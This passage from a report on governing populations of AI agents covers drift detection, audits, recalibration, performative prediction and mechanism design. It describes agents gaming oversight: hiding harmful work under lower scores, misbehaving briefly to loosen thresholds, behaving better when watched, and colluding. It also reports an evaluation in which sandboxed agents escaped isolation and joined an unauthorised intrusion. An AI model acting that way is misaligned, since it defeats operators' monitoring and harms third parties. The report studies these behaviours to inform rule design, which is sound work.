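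This breaks down the change, but the causes may overlap. The cohort may have become more harmful because the newcomers set a bad example, as Vaid's results would suggest. An agent whose developer has replaced its model also counts as a newcomer, even if it keeps its name, which is one reason to test model identity.

### Separating the causes

To tell whether the cohort or its environment has changed, the operator can compare the cohort with new agents that run on the same model, have the same instructions, and have no experience of the rule. If the old agents have learned to work around the rule, the new agents should behave as the old ones used to. If the environment has changed, both groups should behave in the new way. The comparison fails if the new agents inherit the old agents' memories, or if their developer has already adjusted them to the rule.

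Repeating the same test tasks helps too, because it keeps the situation constant. The clear cases look like this:

| Cause | Agents present throughout | Newcomers on the same model | Old agents' answers to fixed test tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing agents adapted | Behave differently | Behave as old agents used to | Change |
| Different agents arrived | Behave as before | Behave as old agents do, while newcomers on other models differ | Stay the same |
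| Environment moved | Behave differently | Behave as old agents now do | Stay the same |

Even a clear case of the first kind does not prove that the rule caused the adaptation. Control topics, like Bridgeford and Helm's questions about candy, can help identify the cause. If agents changed only in the activities the rule covers, the rule is a likely cause. If they changed equally in everything they do, a general update is more likely. Applying two settings of the rule to randomly chosen groups and comparing how they develop would give stronger evidence, provided the groups have little contact.

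None of these comparisons can establish whether a change is harmful. The operator needs random audits for that, in which inspectors examine interactions chosen without regard to their scores. If harmful agents lowered their scores without doing less damage, as in the earlier threshold example, average scores would improve. An operator who inspected only the agents above the threshold would also be wrongly reassured, because the harmful agents found there would fall from 9.3% of the population to 2.3%. A random audit of 500 agents would still find 50 harmful ones, give or take seven.

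Operators can also use random audits to check whether the score still tracks harm, by comparing the inspectors' findings with the scores of the same interactions. Random audits are inefficient because most of them examine harmless work, and confirming a small change in a low rate takes many audits. Operators can add audits of suspicious cases, as long as they record them separately from the random ones.

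### Suspended agents produce no data

A suspension rule removes the agents that an operator most needs to learn about. Suppose, as in the threshold example, that the rule catches about 93% of harmful agents, and that harmful agents grow from 10% to 50% of the population. The average score rises from 0.27 to 0.35 across all agents, but only from 0.250 to about 0.256 among those still active. A monitor that tracks only active agents would take a long time to detect the shift, even though the suspended share of the population has risen from 10% to 47%. The operator should therefore also monitor the number of suspensions and record each agent's last score before suspension.

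The same gap affects cohorts. Removing the worst members can look like deterrence, as with the expulsion rule described earlier, so the fair comparison is between the survivors' present and earlier behaviour.

Past scores cannot show what a suspended agent would do now, because it may have a new model or better instructions, or the original suspension may have been a mistake. One way to find out is to let a small random sample of suspended agents work on low-stakes tasks under close inspection. Their results would not carry over fully to normal conditions, because an agent may behave better when it knows it is being watched.

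## Updating rules as behaviour changes

Once operators know that agents' behaviour has changed, they have to decide which data to base the rule's new settings on. The simplest case is exogenous shift, which is drift that would have happened without the rule, for example because developers keep releasing new models. The operator has to keep updating the rule, but agents' behaviour does not change in response to the updates. Under endogenous shift, the rule itself causes the drift, so every new setting can start another round of change.

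### How much old data to keep

Suppose an operator sets a suspension threshold a fixed distance above honest agents' average score. The operator then needs a current estimate of that average. One method is a sliding window, which uses only the latest $n$ observations. A longer window averages out more noise but includes older data.

If there is one observation per period with a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the average over the window has a variance of $\sigma^2/n$. If the true average also moves by $\delta$ per period, the window describes the system as it was about $n/2$ periods ago and is off by about $\delta n/2$. The expected squared error is therefore

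$$E(n) = \frac{\sigma^2}{n} + \left(\frac{\delta n}{2}\right)^2$$

Its derivative, $-\sigma^2/n^2 + \delta^2 n/2$, is zero when

$$n = \left(\frac{2\sigma^2}{\delta^2}\right)^{1/3}$$

With $\sigma = 1$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the best window is about 27 periods.

| Window | Error from noise | Error from old data | Typical total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 periods | 0.32 | 0.05 | 0.32 |
| 27 periods | 0.19 | 0.14 | 0.24 |
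| 100 periods | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| 300 periods | 0.06 | 1.50 | 1.50 |

Operators rarely know the drift $\delta$. When they are unsure, a shorter window is safer, because a window that is too short adds less error than one that is too long. The best window is 27 periods when $\delta = 0.01$ and 126 periods when the drift is ten times slower. Using 27 periods under the slower drift would raise the typical error from 0.11 to 0.19, while using 126 under the faster drift would raise it from 0.24 to 0.64.

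Gradual forgetting replaces the sharp cut-off with weights that shrink as observations age. After each observation $x_t$, the operator updates the estimate to $m_t = (1-\lambda)\,m_{t-1} + \lambda x_t$. With $\lambda = 2/(n+1)$, this estimate has the same variance and average age as a window of $n$ periods, so the two methods are equally good under steady drift. But 27 periods after a sudden jump, a 27-period window contains no data from before the jump, whereas the fading average still gives that data about 14% of the weight. However, the fading average requires the operator to store only one number.

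Operators can also keep all their data until a drift alarm sounds, then discard it and start again. This works well when changes are sudden and far apart. After 1,000 periods without change, the typical error is 0.03 standard deviations. It works badly under slow drift, which may go undetected for a long time. If the true average has risen steadily by one standard deviation since the last restart, the average of the data since then is half a standard deviation too low.

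### What a limited amount of change costs

An operator choosing between settings has a further difficulty, because the live system shows results only for the setting in force. Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2014), in *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards*, worked out how much reward an operator must lose as a result when the best setting changes over time. In their model, a decision-maker picks one of $K$ options in each of $T$ rounds and receives a reward between 0 and 1. The options' average rewards can change gradually or in jumps, but the largest change in any option's average from each round to the next, summed over all rounds, cannot exceed a variation budget $V$.

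They measure performance by regret, the total reward lost compared with someone who knows the best option in every round. No method can guarantee a regret lower than the order of

$$(KV)^{1/3}\,T^{2/3}$$

and a simple method comes within a small factor of this. It runs a standard learning algorithm, which favours the options with the best record but keeps trying the others, and wipes its memory every $(K\ln K)^{1/3}(T/V)^{2/3}$ rounds. For five thresholds, 10,000 rounds and a budget of 1, that means a restart about every 930 rounds. With a budget of 8, it means one about every 230.

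The exponents come from the same trade-off as the best window. For rules with a continuous setting, such as a tax rate, Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2013), in *Non-stationary Stochastic Optimization*, bound the regret of a method that restarts every $\Delta$ rounds by

$$\frac{T}{\Delta}\,G(\Delta) + 2\Delta V$$

(with $T/\Delta$ rounded up). The first term is the regret from relearning after each restart, where $G(\Delta)$ is the algorithm's regret over one stretch compared with the best fixed setting. The second is the regret from using old data between restarts. If $G(\Delta)$ grows like $\sqrt{\Delta}$, the sum is smallest when $\Delta$ is proportional to $(T/V)^{2/3}$, and the regret is then of order $V^{1/3}T^{2/3}$.

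*Nonstationary Stochastic Multiarmed Bandits* (2021) briefly explains why no method can do better. In its argument, conditions stay constant for a block of rounds, during which one option is slightly better than the rest. The margin is so small that the block ends at about the time a careful operator could have identified the best option. A different option may then become the best, making everything the operator has learned useless.

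With a fixed budget, eight times as many rounds produce four times the regret, so the loss per round halves. In a system that never changed, regret would grow like $\sqrt{T}$, or by a factor of 2.8. But if the budget grows in proportion to $T$, as it would if agents kept changing at a constant rate, no method can reduce the average loss per round to zero. The result is therefore more encouraging for populations that settle down between changes than for those that never do. The operator also has to know $V$ to time the restarts, but can only guess it in a live system.

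The 2013 analysis also covers an environment that reacts to the operator's past choices, as long as the total change stays within the budget. But regret still compares those choices with the best ones for the conditions that actually arose. If agents had learned to hide harmful work because of a badly chosen rule, the operator could have low regret from then on and still be much worse off than if it had chosen a different rule.

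### When the rule moves its own target

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) deals with this problem by making the data depend explicitly on the decision. In the paper, $\theta$ stands for the parameters of a predictive model, but it can equally stand for the settings of a governance rule. The distribution map $D(\theta)$ gives the distribution of the data once $\theta$ is in force. The Lucas critique is the claim that this map is not constant. A loss function $\ell(z;\theta)$ measures how badly $\theta$ does on an observation $z$.

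Operators who recalibrate on the latest data choose

$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta_t)}\,\ell(z;\theta)$$

A setting is performatively stable if recalibration leaves it unchanged. It is performatively optimal if it minimises $\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta)}\,\ell(z;\theta)$, the expected loss of a setting $\theta$ on the data that $\theta$ itself produces.

Suppose a marketplace gives each agent a free daily allowance of $\theta$ hours of computing time and charges for anything beyond it. Agents use $1+\varepsilon\theta$ hours a day on average, and each month the operator resets the allowance to the previous month's average daily use. The allowance starts at $\theta = 0$ and changes as follows.

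| Response $\varepsilon$ | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 4 | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.75 | 1.875 | settles at 2 |
| 1.2 | 1 | 2.2 | 3.64 | 5.37 | grows without limit |
| −0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.625 | settles at 0.67 |

With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, every update halves the distance to the stable allowance, $1/(1-\varepsilon) = 2$. With $\varepsilon = 1.2$, an extra hour of allowance adds 1.2 hours of use, so each update is larger than the last.

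Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated recalibration converges to a single stable point if

$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta}$$

Here $\varepsilon$ limits how far the data can move for each unit of change in the setting. This movement is measured by the earth mover's distance, the average distance that probability must be shifted to turn one distribution into the other. The constant $\gamma$ is the minimum curvature of the loss, which limits how far the best setting can jump, and $\beta$ measures how strongly the data affect the slope of the loss. In the allowance example, where the operator in effect minimises squared error, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are equal, so the response must be smaller than one in absolute value. If any of the conditions fails, recalibration never converges in some cases.

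There may also be no stable point to converge to. The risky trade in the earlier example was profitable at an audit rate of 10% but not at 15%. Suppose all the agents are identical, and the operator audits at 15% after a week with many risky trades and at 10% after a week with few. The agents then make the risky trade one week and not the next, and the audit rate keeps alternating between 10% and 15%. Perdomo and colleagues give an abstract example with the same structure, and *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) also uses it to show how abrupt responses can destabilise retraining.

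A more varied population would help here, because the number of risky trades would fall gradually as the audit rate rose. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) traces the reason to a 1950s argument by the economists Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon. If the outcome varies continuously with the published forecast and stays within fixed limits, at least one forecast will come true after publication.

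### Why a stable rule can be a bad one

A rule that survives recalibration can still be a poor choice. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) constructs a case in which the only stable setting is the worst one available. The paper's example is algebraic, but it can be illustrated with an operator who provides an amount $\theta$ of human review for difficult tasks, up to a maximum of 10, and agents who take on an amount $z$ of such tasks. The operator's net benefit is $\theta z - \theta^2/2$, because review is worth more when agents take on more of these tasks, and its cost rises with the square of the amount provided. Agents take on more of them when more review is available, with $z = 0.6\,\theta$.

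At $\theta = 5$, agents take on 3 units and the net benefit is 2.5. The operator recalibrates on these data and cuts review to 3, which would raise the benefit to 4.5 if $z$ stayed at 3. Agents respond by taking on only 1.8 units, and the benefit falls to 0.9. The next recalibration cuts review to 1.8, and the benefit drops to 0.32. Each cut looks like an improvement when judged on the latest data, but repeated cuts eventually leave no review, difficult work or benefit.

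The convergence condition holds throughout, since the response of 0.6 is below the limit of 1. Once agents have responded, the benefit is $0.1\,\theta^2$, so the maximum amount of review is optimal. The maximum is not stable, because the data at that setting always make a cut in review look beneficial.

Stable and optimal settings are often closer together than this. Perdomo and colleagues prove that the distance between them is at most proportional to the strength of the response. In one of their examples, where a forecast slightly affects the outcome of a coin toss, typical numbers give an expected squared error of 0.2006 for the stable forecast and 0.2000 for the optimal one. The bound is useful when agents respond weakly, but Miller and colleagues show that it can be too loose to rule anything out, as it is in the review example.

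Checking that a rule is stable is also much easier than checking that it is optimal. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) points out that stability is a property of a single setting. An operator can test it by recalibrating on current data and seeing whether the setting changes. To confirm that a setting is optimal, the operator would have to know how agents would behave under every other setting.

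Even the optimal setting can be a bad one if the loss function measures the wrong thing. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish two ways of reducing loss: learning, which means fitting the present data better, and steering, which means pushing the population towards data with a lower loss. A deterrent is supposed to work by steering. But if an operator measures loss by how often the toxicity score misclassifies agents, the optimal rule may make agents easier to classify without making them less harmful.

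### Both kinds of shift at once

In a live system, some agents react to the rule while others change for their own reasons. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, combine the two in a mixture:

$$D_t(\theta) = (1-\alpha_t)\,D(\theta) + \alpha_t P_t$$

A share $\alpha_t$ of the data comes from a source $P_t$ that is unaffected by the rule but may change over time. The rest responds to $\theta$ as before. The stable setting now moves, so recalibration can at best follow it.

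They prove that the data from the unresponsive source make convergence easier. The condition becomes

$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{(1-\alpha_{\min})\,\beta}$$

where $\alpha_{\min}$ is the smallest share that this source ever has. In the allowance example, a response of 1.2 made the allowance grow without limit. If more than a sixth of the agents ignored the allowance, it would settle. Lee and Zrnic also show that the total loss from repeated recalibration, compared with always using the current stable setting, is at most a constant times the initial distance from that setting plus the total distance it later moves.

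The constant can be large. Suppose a quarter of the agents ignore the allowance and use one hour on average, while the others respond with $\varepsilon = 1.2$. Average use is then $1 + 0.9\,\theta$, and the allowance converges to 10 hours, but slowly, with a third of the initial gap remaining after ten updates. If the unresponsive agents raised their average use by 0.1 hours, the stable allowance would rise by 0.25 hours. A system close to the limit of convergence therefore magnifies outside changes and adjusts to them slowly.

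Lee and Zrnic tested the theory on credit data for 30,000 people, using a formula for how applicants alter their features to get a better score. A larger share of unresponsive agents made recalibration more accurate when that group stayed constant, but less accurate when it changed at random in every round.

These guarantees concern the stable setting, which may be a bad one. The framework also assumes that agents respond fully and immediately to each new rule, and that the operator sees the result before the next update.

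### Acting on old information

An operator who updates often can still be reacting to events that are long past, because audits take time and reports have to pass through several hands. Itkin (2026), in *Delayed Repression and Emergent Instability in Adaptive Multi-Agent Systems*, shows that this delay alone can destabilise a population. A fraction $x$ of agents behave in a way that Itkin calls radical, which earns them an extra $a$ but exposes them to a penalty $C$. The chance of the penalty depends on how many agents were radical $\Delta$ time units ago:

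$$\frac{dx}{dt} = x(1-x)\left[a - C\,p\big(x(t-\Delta)\big)\right], \qquad p(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-k(x-x_c)}}$$

The institution punishes rarely when $x$ is well below $x_c$ and almost always when it is well above, and $k$ sets how sharply it switches. At the equilibrium $x^*$, the expected penalty exactly cancels the gain. Without delay, the population returns to this point after a small disturbance. With delay, the institution is still lenient while radical behaviour spreads, and still harsh after it has receded. The equilibrium becomes unstable when the delay exceeds

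$$\Delta_c = \frac{\pi}{2\,k\,a\,x^*(1-x^*)(1-a/C)}$$

and the population then swings back and forth within limits. For $a = 2$, $C = 7$, $k = 10$ and $x_c = 0.72$, the critical delay is 0.47 time units. Doubling the sharpness to 20 reduces it to about 0.25, so an institution that reacts more decisively needs fresher information.

Itkin then simulated 240 agents in six communities for 500 steps. Agents choose between loyal, moderate and radical behaviour, and their risk of punishment depends on an alarm signal from $\Delta$ steps earlier. Itkin compared agents that ignore the signal, agents that react to its current value without memory, and agents that use Q-learning to learn from rewards and punishments. The table shows how many of 50 runs were "runaway", meaning that radical agents exceeded 40% of the population at some point in the second half of the run.

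| Delay in steps | Ignore the signal | React without memory | Q-learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| 4 | 0% | 80% | 18% |
| 8 | 0% | 96% | 32% |
| 14 | 0% | 96% | 50% |
| 20 | 0% | 96% | 66% |

The agents that ignore the signal are immune by construction, since the institution cannot affect them. Reactive agents become radical whenever the reported alarm is low, and they change abruptly from mostly stable at a delay of two steps to mostly runaway at three. Itkin concludes that learning protects a population because agents remember past punishments. But the Q-learning agents also act at random 8% of the time, and Itkin says such randomness damps oscillations, so memory may not be the only reason they are protected. Even without any delay, only about 42% of their runs were stable.

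The word "runaway" also overstates the outcome, since the average share of radical agents in the second half of those runs never exceeded 30%. Raising the cut-off from 40% to 50% lowers the rate for reactive agents at a delay of 20 from 96% to 64%. The order of the agent types stays the same for cut-offs from 30% to 50%.

In a separate experiment with Q-learning agents and a delay of 15 steps, raising the sharpness $k$ from 3 to 40 increased runaway outcomes from 16% to 64%. Itkin also let a learning regulator choose how strongly to punish, based on the same delayed information. Runaway outcomes fell from 32% to 20% and milder oscillations rose from 32% to 40%, but with 50 runs the improvement could be due to chance.

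These agents are far simpler than language models. A language-model agent that sees the current alarm level but keeps no record of earlier weeks would have the same weakness as the reactive agents. One with a long memory might learn to anticipate and exploit the cycle.

The result also complicates the choice of window. The data in a 27-period window are 13 periods old on average, plus any delay in collecting them. If agents take time to adjust, the window that filters noise best can help cause swings that the operator then mistakes for outside drift.

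### Playing for the next rule

So far, agents have responded only to the rule in force, but agents that expect an update can also influence it through their behaviour. Economists call one form of this the ratchet effect. Soviet factories, for example, held back production because planners raised the target of any factory that exceeded it.

Suppose an agent earns a bonus of 1 for each task above its weekly target, and the operator sets next week's target equal to this week's output. An extra task earns 1 this week but raises next week's target by one, which reduces next week's bonus by 1. If the agent values next week's earnings at 95% of this week's, the extra task is worth 0.05 to it. A bonus that was effective in a simulation with a fixed target would have almost no effect under this rule.

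Agents have less reason to hold back if the target depends on the whole population's average. In a population of 1,000, one agent's extra task raises the average by a thousandth of a task, so an independent agent loses almost nothing by working hard. But a developer that runs 300 of the agents bears 30% of the loss from a higher target, so an extra task is worth only about 0.7 to it. If one developer runs all 1,000, the value falls back to 0.05.

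Agents can also behave worse for a while to obtain a looser rule. In the earlier threshold example, harmful agents had a mean score of 0.45 and the best threshold was about 0.377. Suppose the operator uses audits to re-estimate the mean scores of honest and harmful agents every month. If harmful agents raised their mean to 0.65 for one month, the recalculated threshold would be 0.464. When they returned to 0.45, 61% of them would escape suspension, up from 7%. However, the operator would suspend nearly all of them during the month at 0.65, so the tactic is worthwhile only if suspensions are short or new accounts are easy to obtain.

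Which side leads depends on how often each side updates. The usual theory treats the decision-maker as the leader, who commits to a rule that agents then respond to. In *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?*, Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021) studied decision-makers and agents who both learn over time. They showed that a decision-maker who updates faster than the agents becomes the follower, because the agents can settle on a behaviour and let the rule adapt to it. They also found that both sides prefer this reversal in some standard settings, so an operator should not assume that leading is always better.

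### Slower updates, smaller steps and trials

Waiting longer between updates gives agents time to finish responding, so the operator recalibrates on settled behaviour. It also weakens the ratchet effect, because a higher target arrives later. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare updating after every observation with collecting many observations before each update. Waiting requires fewer rule changes but more data in total, and tends to work better when the population responds strongly.

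Slow updates let the rule become outdated. With drift of 0.01 standard deviations a day, a setting based on the best window starts out 0.14 standard deviations behind. If the operator keeps it for 90 days, it ends up more than one standard deviation behind. Slow updates therefore suit a population that reacts strongly to the rule but otherwise changes little.

A limit on step size lets the operator update often but move only part of the way each time. If the allowance in the earlier example had a response of −1.2, so that agents used less when they were given more, full updates would overshoot by a growing amount, giving 1, −0.2, 1.24, −0.49 and so on. Moving only halfway each time gives 0.5, 0.45 and 0.455, which is almost exactly the stable value. Keeping some old data has a similar effect. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami,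 2024) proves that recalibrating on data from several earlier rounds converges for a broader class of problems than using the latest round alone. Old data can therefore help stabilise a rule when its own updates change behaviour, even though they are a drawback under exogenous shift.

Smaller steps do not stabilise the allowance when the response reinforces the rule. With $\varepsilon = 1.2$, the allowance grows without limit at any step size, although steps of one tenth slow the growth enough for someone to notice and intervene.

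Step limits also make it less rewarding for agents to try to influence the rules. If the target in the bonus example moved only a tenth of the way towards the latest output, an extra task would be worth 0.34 to the agent instead of 0.05. If the suspension threshold could rise by at most 0.01 a month, the harmful agents' bad month would let 11% of them escape instead of 61%. But the same limit slows justified changes. When harmful agents grew to half of the population in the earlier example, the best threshold fell from 0.377 to 0.350, and an operator limited to 0.01 a month would need three months to make that change.

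Neither measure can get the rule away from a bad stable point, since both only change how the rule approaches it. To get away, the operator has to find out how agents respond to other settings, for example through a randomised trial that applies two settings to randomly chosen halves of the population. In the review example, the operator could offer 4.5 units to one half and 5.5 to the other. Once the agents had responded, the net benefits would be about 2.0 and 3.0, correctly showing that more review is better, whereas recalibration gave a lower setting of 3.

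Lee and Zrnic analyse a method that repeats such trials and moves the rule towards the better half each time. If the loss after agents' response is convex, meaning that its graph has a single valley, the method's total loss compared with the optimal setting is at most of the order of

$$d\,\sqrt{T}\,\Big(1 + \sum_t \Delta_t\Big)$$

where $d$ is the number of settings that the operator adjusts at once and $\Delta_t$ is the distance that the optimum moves in round $t$. Miller and colleagues propose using the data differently. The operator first fits a model of how agents respond and then calculates the best setting from it. In the review example, two trial settings would be enough to discover that $z = 0.6\,\theta$. This needs less data, but the answer will be wrong if agents respond differently outside the range that the operator has tried.

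Trials also put half of the population under what turns out to be the worse setting, and they need a lot of data to detect small differences. To distinguish a harm rate of 5% from one of 6% with the usual 5% significance level and 80% power, an operator needs about 8,000 audited interactions in each half. The trial must last long enough for agents to adapt, or it will measure only their first reaction. If the halves trade with each other or share records, behaviour can spread between them, as cheating did in Vaid's experiments, and the measured difference will be misleading. Agents who know the operator will adopt the more successful setting can also misbehave under the one they dislike. A single agent has little influence on the average of a large group, but a developer with hundreds of agents in each half could change the result.

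## Designing rules that rely less on a fixed population

Recalibration, step limits and trials all correct a rule after agents have changed. A designer can also prepare for such changes by simulating how agents would respond to each setting, choosing a setting that works for many different populations, or planning from the start to revise the rule.

### Simulating the response in advance

In the earlier audit example, a risky trade gained an agent 1 and an audit brought a penalty of 8. At an audit rate of 12.5%, the expected penalty equals the gain, and we assume that agents then trade safely. Suppose each risky trade also does 2 units of harm to others, and each audit costs the operator 4. In a simulation whose scripted agents always take the risk, an audit rate of $g$ gives a loss of $2 + 4g$ per trade, so the best rate appears to be zero. If the agents respond to audits, a rate of 12.5%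 prevents all the harm at a cost of 0.5 per trade.

Game theorists call this situation a Stackelberg game. A leader commits to a choice, the followers observe it and respond in their own interest, and the leader chooses with that response in mind. If $J$ is the operator's objective and $\pi^*(g)$ stands for the policies that agents would adopt under the rule $g$, the leader's choice is

$$g^* = \arg\max_g \; J\big(g,\, \pi^*(g)\big)$$

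Calibration with scripted agents uses a fixed $\pi$ in place of $\pi^*(g)$.

The most direct way to find $\pi^*(g)$ is to let simulated agents learn from scratch under every setting, which is slow. The AI Economist (2022), a system for designing taxes, had two layers of learning instead. In the inner layer, simulated workers adapted to the taxes, and in the outer layer, a planner adjusted the taxes. Evans, Ganesh and colleagues (2025), in *ADAGE*, turned this design into a general framework. Each of their agents has a policy of the form

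$$\pi_i(a_i \mid o_i, \hat\theta_i)$$

where $o_i$ is what the agent observes about its situation and $\hat\theta_i$ is what it can see of the settings $\theta$ that the leader controls. Agents encounter many settings during training, so each learns a single policy that covers all of them. When the leader tries a new tax rate, behaviour changes at once, because the tax rate is one of the policy's inputs.

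Evans and colleagues tested whether one such policy can replace repeated retraining. Their agent was a market maker, a trader that continuously offers both to buy and to sell, with a weight that set how much it valued profit over market share. A single policy that took this weight as an input behaved much like five policies they trained separately, one for each weight. But they evaluated it only on the five weights used in training, so the test provides no evidence about other weights.

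Evans and colleagues also simulated a government that taxed income and assets while households chose how much to work and save. Under the taxes the government learned to set, households worked and saved less and consumed more than without taxes, and welfare was higher. A simulation with scripted households would have missed these responses. However, the researchers did not compare these taxes with ones calibrated on households that never adapt, so the gain from anticipating households' responses is unknown.

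*LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses the same language model, Llama 3.1 8B, for both the workers and the planner. The hundred workers have different personas and skill levels based on American census data, and they choose how many hours to work. The planner can move each of seven tax rates by up to 20 percentage points a year, and the revenue goes back to the workers in equal shares. Workers and planner receive no further training and learn only from records of earlier results that the software adds to their prompts.

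The planner did much better when workers had time to adjust. It reached 62% of the estimated best welfare with a tax year of 8 steps, compared with 85% for 64 steps and 90% for 128 or 256. Workers needed about 120 steps to settle after a tax change, so a planner that changed taxes sooner judged each one by a temporary reaction. The planner had more than 20 tax years in every version, and it had more of them when they were shortest than when they were longest.

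The planner's final taxes raised welfare 93% above the level under current American rates. Karten and colleagues write in their abstract that the planner improves on the standard method of the economist Emmanuel Saez, but in their main comparison the taxes labelled "Saez" raised welfare more, by 114%. They found those taxes by searching around the planner's own solution.

### What a learned response takes for granted

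These simulations replace the assumption that agents ignore the rule with the weaker assumption that they respond to it in a stable way. This is an improvement because it rules out settings that look good only if nobody reacts. But agents' goals, learning methods and available actions can also change.

In the audit example, a small change in goals that raises the gain from a risky trade from 1 to 1.2 means the expected penalty of 1 no longer deters anyone. The operator then loses 2.5 per trade, 2 from the harm and 0.5 from the audits, compared with 2 if there were no audits.

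Another experiment by Evans and colleagues shows how much the assumed quality of reasoning matters. Producers in a simulated market forecast the price of a good, and their forecasts determine how much they supply. In laboratory versions, prices fluctuate more with human participants than they would with perfectly rational ones. When Evans and colleagues penalized the simulated producers for processing information and fitted the size of the penalty to the human data, the average error fell from 0.013 to 0.005. The fitted penalty then also has to stay constant, but for AI agents it could change whenever a developer switches to a better model.

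In *LLM Economist*, Karten and colleagues wrote part of the learning process into the prompts. One sample prompt tells a worker that reducing its hours lowered its utility, so it should work more. A live agent without this advice might adjust more slowly or not at all. The researchers acknowledge that a different model could change both the speed of convergence and the level of welfare.

Agents may also do things that the simulation does not allow. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026) describes an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026 in which about 1,200 agents were supposed to work in isolation but found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in an unauthorised intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A simulation that gave agents no way to communicate could not have predicted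 this, however well its agents learned.

### Choosing for the worst population

A designer who cannot predict how agents will change can list the populations that seem possible and choose the setting with the best worst-case result across them. Suppose the gain from a risky trade is 1 in the calibrated population but might rise to 2, and the designer puts the chance of that rise at 10%. The table shows the operator's loss per trade.

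| Audit rate | Gain of 1 | Gain of 2 | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 12.5% | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.7 | 2.5 |
| 25% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

A rate of 12.5% is best on average, and a rate of 25% is best in the worst case. If no shift occurs, the higher rate costs the operator 1.0 per trade instead of 0.5, or an extra 5,000 over 10,000 trades. It is better on average only if the chance of a shift exceeds 25%.

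With this tradeoff, the operator needs neither a reliable probability nor a way to detect the shift. Agents could switch between the two gains every day, and the loss would never exceed 1.0. This limit also holds for any mixture of the two types, because each agent here decides independently.

When agents affect one another, the list has to include mixtures of types as well as each type alone. In the earlier example of exploiters and honest agents, harm was greatest in a half-and-half mixture.

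The main objection to worst-case choice is that the result depends on which populations the designer lists. If the list is too short, the guarantee may not cover the population that actually occurs, and if it is too long, a single extreme case can determine the rule. Suppose the designer adds a population in which a risky trade gains 5. Deterring these agents would take an audit rate of 62.5%, at a cost of 2.5 per trade, which is more than the harm they do. The worst-case loss is now 2.0 with no audits, 2.5 at a rate of 12.5%, 3.0 at 25% and 2.5 at 62.5%. Worst-case choice therefore favors having no audits, although they work well in both of the other populations.

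One remedy is to compare each setting with the best one for the same population, then choose the setting whose largest shortfall across populations is smallest. No inexpensive setting works against the extreme agents, and the comparison allows for this. The largest shortfall is 1.5 both with no audits and at a 12.5% audit rate, 1.0 at 25% and 2.0 at 62.5%, so 25% is again the best choice.

In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government's industry department, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) suggest that organisations build a range of plausible counterparties to test against when they do not know whom their agents will meet. They consider this weaker evidence than joint tests with the real agents, because it depends on guesses about how other organisations build their agents. The cheating rates Gray Swan measured, from 0.8% to 50.9%, would give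 a designer a realistic range for today's models, but the next model may fall outside it.

### Rules that make honesty the best choice

Under some rules, an agent's best action does not depend on who else is present. Suppose an operator auctions an hour of computing time, and the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. An agent that values the hour at 10 can do no better than bid 10. If the highest rival bid is 7, the agent pays 7 whether it bids 10 or 15, and if it bid less than 7, it would lose an hour it could have bought for less than its value. If the highest rival bid is 12, the agent could win only by paying more than it values the hour. The same reasoning applies to any number of rivals and any bids, so population turnover gives the agent no reason to change its bid. Economists call honest bidding a dominant strategy in this auction, and they call the auction incentive-compatible.

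In an auction where the winner pays its own bid, the best bid depends on the rivals. In the textbook version, where bidders' values are independent and spread evenly between zero and some maximum, each bidder offers half of its value against one rival and 90% against nine. A designer who applied the results of a two-bidder simulation to ten bidders would therefore underestimate their bids.

Audits can have the same property if the operator fixes the rate. At a 25% audit rate, honesty is best for every agent that would gain up to 2 from a risky trade, whatever the others do. But many operators have a fixed number of auditors. If those auditors can review 250 trades a day, they audit 25% of 1,000 trades but only 12.5% of 2,000. A growing population can therefore make cheating worthwhile even if the agents' goals and the number of auditors stay the same.

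Even in the second-price auction, only the bidding strategy is independent of the population. The price still depends on who takes part. An operator who sets a minimum price has to calibrate it like any other setting, because the best minimum depends on how much bidders value the hour.

The guarantee also assumes that each agent cares only about its own gain. An agent that wanted its rivals to pay more could bid 11.9 against a rival's 12, raising the rival's price from 10 to 11.9 at no cost to itself. Some language-model agents may not have stable preferences. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, models voted on a law that would remove them from a group whose fishery could not feed everyone. They approved it 34% of the time, but approval rose to 91% with an added sentence about duty to the community and fell to 2.5% with one about self-interest.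 A mechanism that makes honesty an agent's best strategy may fail if one line in a developer's prompt can change the agent's goals.

The guarantee also does not cover groups of agents that act together. Suppose three bidders value the hour at 10, 8 and 3. If all three bid honestly, the winner pays 8. If the bidder who values it at 8 stays out, the winner pays 3, and the two can agree to share the 5 they save. A developer that runs both agents can save the same amount without an agreement.

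Independent agents can sometimes produce the effects of collusion without communicating. Reid and colleagues cite a study that found margins rose by about 36% in markets with two or three sellers after German petrol stations adopted pricing algorithms. They also point out that one owner can pose as many owners. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers traced more than 1.5 million agents to about 17,000 people, or roughly 90 agents each. They therefore suggest tying every agent's identity to a verified owner. This would let an operator treat one owner's agents as a single bidder, but it would not prevent separate owners from colluding.

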